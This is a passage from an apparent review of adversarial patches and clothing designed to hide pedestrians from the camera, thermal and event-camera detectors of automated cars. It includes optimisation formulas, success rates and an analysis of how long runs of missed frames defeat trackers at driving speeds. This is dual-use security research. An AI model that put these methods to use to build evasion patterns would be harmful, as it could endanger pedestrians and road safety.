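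Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in simulation with stop signs. A pattern optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels in size succeeded in 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 m and 68.3% at 10 to 15 m. When they widened the range to 30 to 416 pixels, success rose to 98.6% at 4 to 5 m but fell to zero at 10 to 15 m, even though the optimisation still covered that distance.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the conflict by giving the broad shapes to the distant views and the fine texture to the near ones, in two ways:

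1. For near views, the software pastes only small pieces of the patch. An adjustment that helps up close then changes local texture and has little influence on the overall design.
2. The optimisation runs in two stages. The first uses mostly distant views and settles the broad shapes. The second uses mostly near views, with a penalty for changing those shapes. To calculate the penalty, the software blurs the old and new patches and compares what is left.

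With both measures, the average success rate in digital tests was 73%. It fell to 66% without the small pieces and to 56% without either measure.

In the physical test, people held the patch on a 72 × 50 cm sheet of paper, and the group photographed them with a phone at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. The average success rate against YOLOv5 was 74%, compared with 65% with the converter alone and 22% without the converter or the measures against the conflict. T-SEA reached 42% under comparable conditions.

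The group also tried to get the same result by strengthening the random changes in Expectation over Transformation (EoT). Tripling the variation in colour and noise lowered the average from 22% to 10%, and a tenfold increase lowered it to 8%. General random changes did not make the pattern withstand the particular way distance changes an image.

An additional test at eight other distances included people without a patch. The gain is the success rate of the optimised patch minus the miss rate without a patch:

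| Distance | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0% | 0% | 39% | 39 |
| 9 m | 0% | 0% | 41% | 41 |
| 15 m | 0% | 0% | 98% | 98 |
| 21 m | 0% | 0% | 93% | 93 |
| 28 m | 0% | 15% | 97% | 97 |
| 38 m | 2% | 1% | 73% | 71 |
| 45 m | 29% | 20% | 65% | 36 |
| 50 m | 98% | 100% | 100% | 2 |

The 100% at 50 m is not evidence that the patch works, because YOLOv5 missed nearly everyone at that distance even without it. At 45 m the patch still removed about half of the detections YOLOv5 would otherwise have made. Over all eight distances, the reported average of 76% drops to a gain of about 60 percentage points after subtracting the people YOLOv5 missed without the patch. The group had limited its main tests to 41 m because detectors became unreliable beyond that.

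The results from 15 to 28 m are the most worrying for driving. The detector found everyone without a patch at those distances, and a car at 30 mph needs around 15 m to brake. The short useful range of the earlier T-shirt was therefore a weakness of that design, and pedestrians can't count on distance to defeat every pattern. But this patch was large, flat and hand-held. It was also weakest at 5 and 9 m, so the conflict between working at close range and working at long range remained.

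The group also made full outfits, using AdvTexture's wrap-around cropping. Seen from the front and back, these outfits had an average success rate of 76% across the distances, compared with 37% for an AdvTexture outfit. From the side, the rates were 61% and about 46%. Clothes with random colours hardly ever worked from any direction.

However, much of the 76% comes from counting badly fitting boxes as missed detections. That average was measured at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and it fell to 39% at 0.1. Cheng and colleagues explain that this pattern contains small human-like shapes, which YOLOv5 sometimes detected instead of the wearer. A car might still brake for such a box, but if the box were half the wearer's height, software that judged distance from box height would, by the pinhole relation, place the wearer twice as far away. Outfits designed against Deformable DETR and a version of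 RetinaNet contained no such shapes and kept success rates of 68% and 69% at a threshold of 0.1.

### Building the pattern from larger blocks

Bagley and colleagues took a simpler approach to the loss of detail, which was to leave less of it in the pattern. Their software divides the patch into superpixels, small areas of uniform colour with irregular borders. It groups pixels that are close both in position and in colour, measuring the difference between a pixel and the centre of a group as

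$$\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is the distance across the patch, $D_c$ the difference in colour and $\omega$ the weight given to position. Each pixel joins the most similar group, and every group then takes its average colour. When a distant camera mixes neighbouring pixels inside such an area, the colour stays the same. Mixing changes the pattern only along the borders.

Earlier researchers fixed the areas before optimising an attack. Bagley and colleagues regroup the pixels at every step, so the borders can move wherever they lower the detector's score most. They also pass the gradient back through the grouping. In a group of 50 pixels, for example, each pixel contributes one fiftieth of the shared colour, so the software can calculate how changing that pixel would affect the score.

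Patches with fewer than about 1,000 areas had little effect on YOLOv2, and adding more brought no clear improvement. In digital tests on INRIA, the two selected patches lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 22.23 and 16.28, compared with 24.97 for the 2019 patch and 92.23 for random colours. Grouping the pixels into areas only after optimisation gave 30.64, so the benefit came from optimising the areas, not from a blocky appearance alone.

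For physical tests, the group put a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen could show each patch at exactly the same size, place and angle, and the figure's posture never changed. With printed shirts, a difference in results between two patterns may come from a new fold or a slightly different step. The screen removes those causes and makes many repeat tests practical.

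They filmed the figures from 2 to 9 m away with the optimised patches, a black screen and random noise. For each video, they averaged the highest detection score from each frame. This average shows gradual changes, whereas a success rate changes only when a score crosses the confidence threshold. The figures became harder to detect at longer distances even with the black screen or noise, and the effect of all the optimised patches also tended to fade. The superpixel patches, which use larger blocks, did better than the 2019 patch at most distances, but their effect still depended on distance, and the results jumped unexpectedly at some distances.

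These tests used a screen on a cardboard figure, which leaves out printing, folds and moving limbs, so they are more reliable for comparing designs than for predicting how a shirt will perform. When real people carried the patches and moved about, both the superpixel patch and the 2019 patch failed to hide them in most of the positions and rotations tested.

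## Motion: why a detector must be fooled in many frames in a row

The cardboard figures in those tests never changed posture, but a pedestrian in front of a car usually does. Each step swings the arms across the print, turns the torso slightly and moves the folds in the cloth. If the car is also moving, the distance and often the viewing angle change between frames. A pattern that hides its wearer in one frame may therefore fail in the next, a thirtieth of a second later.

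Motion also blurs the image, because anything that moves while the camera gathers light for a frame leaves a smear. The invented camera from the distance example has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If its exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, a pedestrian crossing 10 m away at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 cm in that time, which smears the print sideways by about 3 pixels. A sleeve swinging at 4 m/s at the same distance smears by 8 pixels. If the car turns by 20° a second, everything in view smears by about 7 pixels. A 40 cm patch is 40 pixels wide at 10 m, so its broad shapes survive this blur, but narrow stripes at right angles to the movement do not. Blur gets worse at night, when cameras need longer exposures.

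### Walking people in rebuilt street scenes

Most of the methods described so far optimise a pattern on separate images. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) optimised theirs on people moving through streets. They used 3D Gaussian splatting to rebuild scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of camera and lidar recordings from self-driving cars. They then placed 14 animated pedestrians, with movements recorded from real people, on hand-drawn paths through these scenes. The rebuilt scenes include depth, so a parked car can hide part of a pedestrian, and the software matches the light on the clothes to the surroundings.

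Their loss contains a term that penalises differences between the detector's scores for the person in neighbouring frames. If the score is 0.1 in one frame and 0.6 in the next, the software treats the 0.1 as fixed, so it can reduce the penalty only by lowering the 0.6.

In digital tests against YOLOv5, the full method had a success rate of 84.95%. The rate fell to 59.83% when the optimisation left out movement, and to 74.52% when it left out the term for neighbouring frames. In a separate test, the pattern worked about equally well on people who walked (77.25%), ran (79.10%) or hopped in mid-walk (78.96%). The strongest of the fourteen older methods in the main comparison was FAB-Attack, a 2025 method for cloth under motion blur, which averaged 43.64% across three detectors and three collections of driving scenes. The new pattern averaged 72.88%.

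The group also filmed a real person walking. YOLOv5 detected the wearer of the new pattern in 7.5% of daytime frames and 25.4% of nighttime frames. It detected the wearer of the AdvReal pattern in 94.1% of frames by day and 80.3% at night, so it could detect a walking person in both conditions. In its designers' photographs, AdvReal had hidden people from YOLOv5 most of the time. The distances and the amount of patterned cloth may have differed, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that results from still photographs hold for people who are walking.

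A detection rate of 25.4% can mean a detection in about every fourth frame, or three seconds of misses followed by one second of detections. A car's tracker would respond very differently to these two cases.

### How a tracker opens and drops a track

For each person it follows, a tracker predicts the position in the next frame from the last position and speed. It then compares the prediction with the new boxes, usually by how much they overlap, and uses the best match to correct its estimate. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe two thresholds that protect this process from detection errors:

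- The tracker opens a track only after H detections in a row, which filters out brief false detections.
- It drops a track only after R misses in a row, so a short gap does not erase a real person.

During a gap in detections, the track "coasts", as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it. The tracker keeps moving the person along the predicted path and widens the uncertainty around their position. With R = 6, a detection after five misses keeps the track in place and resets the miss count to zero.

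Wang and colleagues, who ran the stop-sign simulations, list the settings of Baidu Apollo, of Autoware.AI, another driving software package, and of a tracker from a research paper. Jia and colleagues used values that earlier tracking research had recommended for video at 30 frames per second. The last column assumes that frame rate for all four:

| Tracker | Detections in a row to open a track (H) | Misses in a row to drop it (R) | Time to drop it |
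|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware.AI | 3 | 5 | 0.17 s |
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.20 s |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 | 1.33 s |
| Recommended values | 6 | 60 | 2.00 s |

Some trackers add other rules. The self-driving competition car in *aUToTrack* (2019) drops an established track after five misses but a new one after a single miss. The highway tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) drops a confirmed track after half a second of misses rather than a set number of frames. The camera and radar tracker in *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) drops a track after 20 misses in a row. It also drops a track if a score for how consistently the object has been visible falls below 60%, so scattered misses can end a track without a long run.

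A lost track does not immediately cause a crash. In a safety calculation for a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes that the tracker loses the car after 9 misses in a row and that 5 more misses lead to a collision.

### How likely a run of misses is

The T-shirt by Xu and colleagues hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of filmed frames. If frames were independent, the probability that the detector would miss the wearer in all of six given frames would be 0.57⁶, or 0.034. For a pattern that succeeds in 90% of frames, the probability would be 0.53 for six frames but only 0.015 for forty in a row, so a pattern with a high success rate per frame may still rarely defeat a tracker with a large R.

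These probabilities apply to one window of R frames, and a longer approach offers more windows. Two seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 55 overlapping windows of six frames, and the tracker loses the person if any one of them consists entirely of misses. The next table still assumes independent frames:

| Miss rate per frame | R | Probability in one given window | Probability of at least one such run in 60 frames |
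|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6 | 3.4% | 60% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% | over 99% |
| 57% | 40 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 40 | 1.5% | 4.4% |

A pattern can also keep the tracker from opening a track. Someone who steps out from behind a parked van has no track yet, and with H = 4 the detector must find them in four consecutive frames to open one. At a miss rate of 57%, this would take about 50 frames on average, or 1.7 seconds. If the detector found the person in 97% of frames, it would take four or five frames.

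Jia and colleagues argue that with R = 60 an attack needs a success rate above 98%, because even 59 misses in 60 frames leave one detection that preserves the track. This is true within any 60-frame window. But in a ten-second approach, 60 consecutive misses make up only 20% of the frames, so an attack with a modest average success rate can erase a track if enough of the misses are consecutive.

### Why misses come in clusters

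A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss them in the next, because the person looks nearly the same, in the same light and against nearly the same background. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a car that a detector lost for three frames. A tracker that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would calculate only an 11% probability that the car was still there, while one that allowed for persistent misses would calculate 87.5%.

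*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) represents such clusters with two states, detected and missed, and sets how long the detector stays in each on average. If the overall miss rate is still 57%, but a miss follows a miss with probability 0.9, the probability of missing all six frames in a given six-frame window is 0.57 × 0.9⁵, or 0.34. This is ten times the figure for independent misses. Detections also cluster, which raises the probability of four in a row from 0.034 to 0.28. Clustering therefore makes it easier for a pattern to erase a track and for the car to open a new one.

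A pedestrian's gait can interrupt a long run of missed detections. If an arm crosses the print every half second and the detector finds the person only in that one frame, it misses them in 14 of every 15 frames at 30 frames per second. A tracker with H = 4 and R = 6 then loses the person and never opens a new track, whereas a tracker with R = 40 never loses them.

In their driving simulation, Wang and colleagues removed stop-sign detections at random, at the rate they had measured for each range of distances. This treats the frames within a range as independent, so it may underestimate how often a real attack produces a long run of misses.

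### Clothing optimised over whole videos

*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, from November 2025, describes a shirt, trousers and hat designed for long runs of misses. The software animates a body through a walking cycle at about 1 m/s, and a trained network, rather than a thin plate spline, calculates how the cloth moves with it. The software films each walk with a virtual camera 4 m away that looks down at 40° to 70°, and then computes one loss for the whole video:

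$$L_{seq}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t L_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\gamma L_t}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L_k}}$$

Here $L_t$ is the detector's score for the person in frame $t$, and $\gamma$, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much extra weight the loss gives to frames with high scores. If three frames have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their weights are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.69. The optimisation therefore depends mostly on the frame in which the wearer is easiest to detect, whereas a plain average would weight all three equally.

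The researchers tested the clothes on YOLOv3, digitally and in real videos of about three seconds. They reported the average share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, and the share of videos in which it never found the wearer at all:

| Clothes | Frames missed: digital / physical | Whole videos missed: digital / physical |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% / 86.2% | 73.6% / 39.6% |
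| Without the hat | 70.9% / 61.7% | 22.2% / 12.5% |
| Without the loss for whole videos | 86.1% / 71.3% | 43.1% / 4.2% |
| Without simulated cloth | 58.3% / 56.6% | 13.9% / 2.1% |

The supplement reports 48 physical videos for each set of clothes, so 39.6% corresponds to 19 videos and 4.2% to two. Optimising for whole videos raised the share of missed frames by only 15 percentage points, but it increased the number of walks in which the pedestrian stayed fully hidden from two to 19.

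These results are also good evidence that misses cluster. Each physical video has about 180 frames. If frames were independent, a miss rate of 86.2% would almost never produce 180 misses in a row, yet 19 of the 48 videos had a miss in every frame. The clothes seem to have worked throughout some videos and failed repeatedly in others.

The camera was 2.5 to 3 m high and the wearer started only 3 m away, so the camera filmed them steeply from above. This angle probably explains part of the hat's large effect. It may also have made people harder to detect even without a pattern. In the digital tests, the success rate of the weakest older method rose from 7.3% at 40° to 52.5% at 70°. A car's camera films most pedestrians from a nearly level angle, far outside the range in these tests.

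### AdvSerial: penalising the end of a run

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, also designed clothing for cameras mounted above the road, in their case to test roadside surveillance. Their software optimises the pattern on flat photographs, on separate 3D views and on sequences of eight consecutive frames. For the sequences, the loss is

$$L_{serial}=1-\frac{\sum_t w_t S_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\alpha^{T-t}\Big(1+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\prod_{j=i}^{t-1}S_j\Big)$$

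$S_t$ is close to 1 if the detector misses the person in frame $t$ and close to 0 if it finds them. $T$ is the number of frames, $\alpha$ sets how the weight depends on a frame's place in the sequence, and $\lambda$ sets how much the weight grows during a run of misses. The product stays near 1 only while the run is unbroken, so the penalty for a detection grows with the length of the run it ends.

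Suppose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and the detector finds the person in only one of the eight frames. If that is the first frame, seven misses in a row follow and the loss is 0.03. If it is the fifth, the misses split into runs of four and three and the loss is 0.24. An ordinary average would give both sequences the same loss.

In a simulated crossroads filmed from a height of 4.5 m, YOLOv2's longest run of misses had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. Runs of 11 would be enough to erase a track at the Apollo and Autoware.AI settings, but even 29 would not be enough with R = 40. The group also ran four complete trackers and measured the longest time each lost the person:

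| Tracker | Longest loss, ordinary clothes | Longest loss, new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack depend heavily on the detector's boxes. QDTrack also compares the person's appearance over time, and SiamRPN++ searches each frame for a match to an image of its target without using a person detector. Results from a detector may therefore be weak evidence about a tracker that has other ways to find the person.

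It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the serial loss. Adding it to the other parts of the method raised digital success on YOLOv5 from 86.35% to 89.85%, but those figures measure success in single frames, not the length of runs. The group also used recordings from cars to test Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines images from several cameras and moments in time. It missed people in 36.0% of cases without a pattern and 65.8% with the new one. The much older T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues reached 64.6%, although it was not optimised for long runs.

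For the physical tests, the group filmed printed clothes with a surveillance camera 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors. They report a success rate of 74.8% against YOLOv5, with 392 of 525 images below the confidence threshold of 0.5. The mean confidence for the person fell from 84.30% in ordinary clothes to 39.38%. Videos of different movements show where the pattern was weakest. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 found the person:

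| Clothes | Standing | Swinging the arms | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvTexture | 8.4% | 61.3% | 53.3% | 48.9% |
| AdvReal | 14.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 41.8% |
| New pattern | 8.7% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 15.8% |

AdvTexture hid a standing person as well as the new pattern did, so a test on standing people would not have shown the difference between the two patterns. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose unpatterned parts of the body. That doesn't explain why walking people were easier to detect than running people. If frames were independent, the new pattern would have a 58% chance of producing six misses in a given window for a standing person, but only a 7% chance for a walking one.

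### Misleading a tracker in two or three frames

An attack that moves the detector's box needs far fewer frames than one that removes it. Jia and colleagues placed a digital patch on the back of a car in video clips. The patch erased the car's box and created a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matched the false box to the existing track and estimated that the car was moving sideways. When the attack stopped, the track kept drifting in the wrong direction, and the real car no longer matched it.

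On 20 clips, this attack worked nearly every time when it lasted three frames, while simply hiding the car for three frames worked in at most 25% of cases. A large R protects a car against hiding attacks but makes this attack more harmful, because the false track survives longer. With the recommended values, the false track could last two seconds, and the real car would be missing for at least 0.2 seconds.

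Jia and colleagues recalculated the patch for each video frame, but a pattern printed on a shirt can't change between frames. *PapMOT* (2025) later presented what it describes as the first physical patch attack on trackers that follow several objects. Ordinary hiding patterns might have a similar effect on these trackers by accident, since many of them leave a badly fitting box beside or inside the wearer. The success rates for clothing don't show how often this happens.

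### From a fixed camera to a moving car

Results from fixed cameras help show whether a pattern survives folds, arm swings and changes of posture, since these look much the same from a car. They are less reliable for estimating how many frames in a row the pattern would fool a detector. A person who walks in front of a fixed camera for three seconds stays about the same size in the image, and at the 60 frames per second of the 2025 videos, neighbouring frames are almost identical. Both make unbroken runs of success more likely.

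A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake. It takes 1.9 seconds, or 56 frames at 30 frames per second, to go from 40 m away from a pedestrian to 15 m away. The car travels less than 3 m during six consecutive misses, but 18 m during forty. Over the last 18 m before the car has to brake, a 40 cm patch grows from 12 to 27 pixels wide in the hypothetical camera's image, so the pattern has to work at every size in between.

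The viewing angle may change less than expected as a car approaches a pedestrian. If the two are on a collision course at constant speeds, each sees the other in a constant direction as the distance shrinks, so the camera sees the pedestrian from nearly the same side throughout. A pattern that works poorly from the side, as many do, is therefore likely to keep failing while its wearer crosses the road.

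Most tests that combine moving people with a moving car are simulated, as in *MotionPatch* or the attack by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, in which two pedestrians walked near a car. Cao and colleagues filmed from a real car as it drove at about 7 km/h towards a person standing still with a patch on a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. Once the car was less than 4 m away, a small version of YOLOv4 missed the person for more than two seconds without a break, long enough to erase a track at any setting in the table. The detector missed the person for that long because the car was so slow. At 50 km/h, the car would cover the same 4 m in 0.3 seconds, or about nine frames, and would already be too close to stop in time.

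## Detectors and sensors the pattern was not made for

A pattern can fool one detector for seconds at a time and have almost no effect on another. The wearer can't know which detector an approaching car runs, so on a road the pattern has to transfer, meaning it must work on a detector it was not optimised against.

Xu and colleagues measured transfer digitally by testing each pattern on the detector it was not made for. The pattern optimised against YOLOv2 succeeded in 74% of frames on YOLOv2 but only 10% on Faster R-CNN. The pattern optimised against Faster R-CNN succeeded in 61% of frames on Faster R-CNN and 13% on YOLOv2.

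Simulating the folds of the cloth made the patterns much more successful on the detectors they were designed for, but not on the other detector. There, patterns made without simulated folds had already reached success rates of 11% and 13%, and the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues had reached 10%. A high success rate on one detector is therefore poor evidence that a pattern will work on another.

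### Optimising against several detectors at once

An attacker who doesn't know the target detector can optimise a pattern against several detectors, hoping it will exploit a weakness they share. The simplest way is to minimise the average loss across them, but a pattern with a low average can still fail completely on one detector, just as it can fail in one viewing condition.

Xu and colleagues also tried optimising for the worst case. Leaving out the smoothness penalty, their objective is

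$$\min_{P}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(P)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_i-\frac{1}{N}\Big)^2$$

Here $\phi_i(P)$ is the average loss of pattern $P$ on detector $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner maximisation shifts weight towards the detector that resists the pattern best, and the outer minimisation then improves the pattern on that detector. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the weights closer to equal. If two detectors have losses of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\gamma=2$, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3. With $\gamma=0$, all the weight goes to the detector with the higher loss, and with a very large $\gamma$, the method in effect minimises the plain average of the losses.

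| How the pattern was optimised | Digital success on Faster R-CNN | Digital success on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Against this detector only | 61% | 74% |
| Against the other detector only | 10% | 13% |
| Against both, by average | 32% | 60% |
| Against both, by worst case | 47% | 53% |

The worst-case method gained 15 points on the harder detector and lost 7 on the easier one. Patterns from both methods fooled each detector to some extent, but less well than a pattern made for that detector alone. Xu and colleagues did not test the combined patterns on a third detector, so their results don't show whether such a pattern would fool a detector it was not made for.

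### Patches that transfer on a screen but not on a sweatshirt

Wu and colleagues found much better transfer in digital tests. They pasted patches onto people in COCO photographs and measured each detector's average precision (AP), so a lower number means a stronger attack. C4 and FPN are two versions of Faster R-CNN that use different image features:

| Patch pasted onto each person | Faster R-CNN (C4) | Faster R-CNN (FPN) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
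|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Optimised against Faster R-CNN (C4) | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Optimised against Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Optimised against YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Optimised against YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Optimised against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |

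How well a patch transferred depended heavily on the detector it was optimised against. The YOLOv2 patch worked slightly better against both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches made for them, but the patch made for the C4 version lowered YOLOv3's precision only 8 points more than the plain grey patch did.

Optimising a patch against a second detector did not always help. On YOLOv3, which neither patch had been optimised against, the patch made for two detectors was weaker than the YOLOv2 patch, leaving a precision of 39.0 rather than 18.1. The researchers had added the two detectors' losses together, without worst-case weighting.

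They also retrained detectors from scratch, which gave the same architectures different weights. The YOLOv2 patch lowered the retrained YOLOv2 to 7.5, further than it lowered the original. An attacker who knew the architecture of a car's detector and had similar training images might therefore not need the exact weights.

The two groups measured different things, so these figures do not necessarily contradict the 10% and 13% of Xu and colleagues. They counted only misses, whereas average precision falls with fragmented boxes as well as misses. Covering the torso with plain grey already lowers average precision by 16 to 33 points. The physical test by Wu and colleagues is closer to the result of Xu and colleagues, because the sweatshirts that worked against YOLOv2 transferred poorly to other detectors.

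However, clothes printed to defeat one detector can also work against related ones. The *AdvReal* clothes optimised against YOLOv2 also hid people from YOLOv5 in most photographs taken in good light.

### Two "transferable" patches from April 2026

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* starts from the idea that one part of a detector can make up for an error in another. If a patch lowers only the scores, for example, a well-placed box may still survive. The software therefore minimises three main quantities together:

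- the average confidence of the boxes labelled as a person;
- the overlap between those boxes and the person's true position, weighted by confidence;
- a penalty on pairs of confident boxes that overlap each other, meant to disrupt the merging step.

For boxes $i$ and $j$ with confidences $c_i$ and $c_j$, the third quantity averages

$$\log\!\left(1+e^{\,\mathrm{IoU}_{ij}-\tau}\right)c_i\,c_j$$

over pairs of the most confident boxes, where $\tau$ is the overlap above which the merging step deletes the weaker box. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and both boxes have a confidence of 0.8. At an overlap of 0.7 the penalty is 0.51, and at an overlap of 0.1 it is 0.33. The optimisation therefore pushes the boxes apart, although the paper also describes the aim as making them delete each other, which would require more overlap. Boxes that move apart survive the merging step. The merging step also always keeps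 the highest-scoring box, so it can't hide a person by itself. Unless the scores fall below the threshold, the patch may leave several misplaced boxes instead of hiding the person.

The researchers tested Faster R-CNN and seven versions of YOLO. The headings of their transfer table contradict the text about which axis shows the attacked detector. The text is more plausible, because if the headings were right, a patch made for YOLOv2 would lower Faster R-CNN's precision to about 1, while a patch made for Faster R-CNN itself would leave it at 28.

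On that reading, patches made for the YOLO versions lowered Faster R-CNN's precision on INRIA photographs from 100 to between 32 and 44. This is fairly strong digital transfer, though the table has no plain patch for comparison. Similarity between detectors did not predict transfer well. Of all the patches made for other detectors, the one that worked best on YOLOv9 was made for Faster R-CNN, which is not a YOLO model.

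The comparison with older methods doesn't test whether the new patch transfers to other detectors, because it uses the patch's results on the detector it was optimised against. In the physical tests, volunteers wore the printed patch in offices and corridors, and the detector missed them. But the account of these tests doesn't name the detector, so they may not have tested transfer either. The measurements also stopped at 1.5 m.

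The other paper deals with driving more directly. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, present AdvAD, a patch optimised against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They tested it on those two and on SSD, another one-stage detector, so only SSD was new to the patch. They also tried other combinations of the three, which shows how much a patch loses on a detector left out of the optimisation. The table gives mean average precision over all kinds of object in COCO photographs:

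| Detector under attack | Plain white patch | Patch optimised against the other two detectors | Patch optimised against all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.75 | 28.15 | 22.91 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.61 | 33.87 | 29.40 |
| SSD | 52.07 | 32.08 | 30.65 |

In digital images, a patch made for two common detectors was only 1 to 5 points weaker against a third than a patch made for all three. These are well-known research detectors, though, and a car maker's network may differ from them in architecture, training images and input size.

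AdvAD also changes the detectors' weights during optimisation, but in the opposite direction to the worst-case method. It subtracts more weight from a detector with a higher loss, to stop that detector from dominating. The changing weights made little difference, since removing them raised precision by less than half a point on each detector.

The physical evidence is weaker than the digital results. Zhu and colleagues printed patched photographs and filmed them, then placed printed patches in real scenes, mostly on vehicles. They describe high success rates but give no figure. In the driving simulator CARLA, they put the patches on trucks and ran a detector on images from several viewpoints, but did not test how a simulated car would respond. Neither of the April papers reports how often printed clothing hides a pedestrian from a detector it was not made for.

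### Thermal cameras

An adversarial pattern is harder to carry over to a different sensor than to a different network, because the sensor may not record the pattern at all. An ordinary camera records visible light reflected from the cloth, and ink changes which colours the cloth reflects. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm. A person usually shows up bright against cooler surroundings, and a printed shirt looks much like a plain one because the ink hardly changes the shirt's temperature or how well it radiates heat.

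Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, expect an attack on either visible-light or infrared cameras to fail on the other kind. They describe earlier attacks on thermal detectors that used small light bulbs as heat sources, insulating material, or hot and cold pads, some of which can be hidden inside clothing. A person is also harder to make out on a thermal camera when the surroundings are about as warm as the body.

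*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* combines both effects in a shirt and trousers. Every place on the clothes is either printed fabric or a thin metal film that looks cold to a thermal camera. An earlier design laid a film over the print, which dimmed the colours. Keeping the materials apart avoids this, but each place covered in film is lost to the printed pattern. The choice can be written as

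$$X_i=p_i\,[\text{printed colour},\ \text{body heat}]+(1-p_i)\,[\text{film colour},\ \text{film heat}]$$

where $p_i$ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The software can adjust a colour gradually, but the material is all-or-nothing. At each step it therefore fixes the material at a random selection of places and improves their colours. At the remaining places it keeps the colours fixed and adjusts the choice of material. Without this alternation, digital success fell from nearly 100% to between 46% and 88%, depending on the detector.

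The researchers made separate outfits for detectors that combine the two images at an early, middle or late stage, and for a pair of YOLOv11 detectors that process colour and thermal images separately. Digital success averaged 99.6%. For the physical test, the group filmed the five volunteers indoors and outdoors with a phone and a thermal camera, and took 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos:

| Detector | Ordinary clothes missed | Patterned clothes missed | Attack gain, in points |
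|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 73.5% | 58.3 |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 76.5% | 56.9 |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 79.2% | 63.9 |
| YOLOv11, colour only | 9.4% | 61.2% | 51.8 |
| YOLOv11, thermal only | 11.6% | 64.4% | 52.8 |

The average physical success rate was 71.0%. About 14 points of that were misses that also happened with ordinary clothes, so the gain was about 57 points. The adversarial clothes clearly affected both sensors, though a badly fitting bounding box again counted as a miss.

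The two YOLOv11 rows show only that both detectors missed the person at the same moment between 26% and 61% of the time. The group also kept only one image pair per second, so the results can't show whether a tracker would have lost the wearer.

In a digital transfer test, the outfits made for the three fusion detectors succeeded at most 1% of the time against YOLOv11, but more than 90% of the time against two older fusion detectors. An outfit optimised against all the main detectors together succeeded 94.8%, 76.4%, 97.4% and 99.0% of the time against four detectors not used in the optimisation.

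Optimising against several detectors helped here, unlike in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The improvement was modest because the outfit made for late fusion alone had already reached 91.2%, 71.2%, 97.0% and 91.8% on the same four.

### Event cameras

An event camera does not take whole frames. Each of its pixels reports an event only when the brightness there has changed enough since its last event:

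$$\left|\log I(t)-\log I(t_0)\right|\ge\theta$$

Here $I(t)$ is the brightness now, $I(t_0)$ the brightness at the last event, and $\theta$ the threshold. With $\theta=0.2$, a rise in brightness of about 22% or a fall of about 18% triggers a new event. The camera responds within microseconds. An ordinary camera leaves 30 milliseconds between frames, and a car at 60 km/h travels half a metre in that time.

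The camera in these tests does not record colour. If a red area and a green area are equally bright, it does not register the border between them, so a pattern that relies on colour may lose its effect. A printed pattern can still have an effect through differences in brightness, because a border between black and white produces events whenever the wearer moves.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, optimised black-and-white clothing for this kind of camera. Their software animated a 3D person with recorded human movements, converted the video into simulated events and ran them through RVT, a detector trained on event recordings from cars. It then traced the detector's scores back to the clothes, much as the 3D methods for ordinary cameras do. The table shows how digital success depended on which parts of the body carried the pattern:

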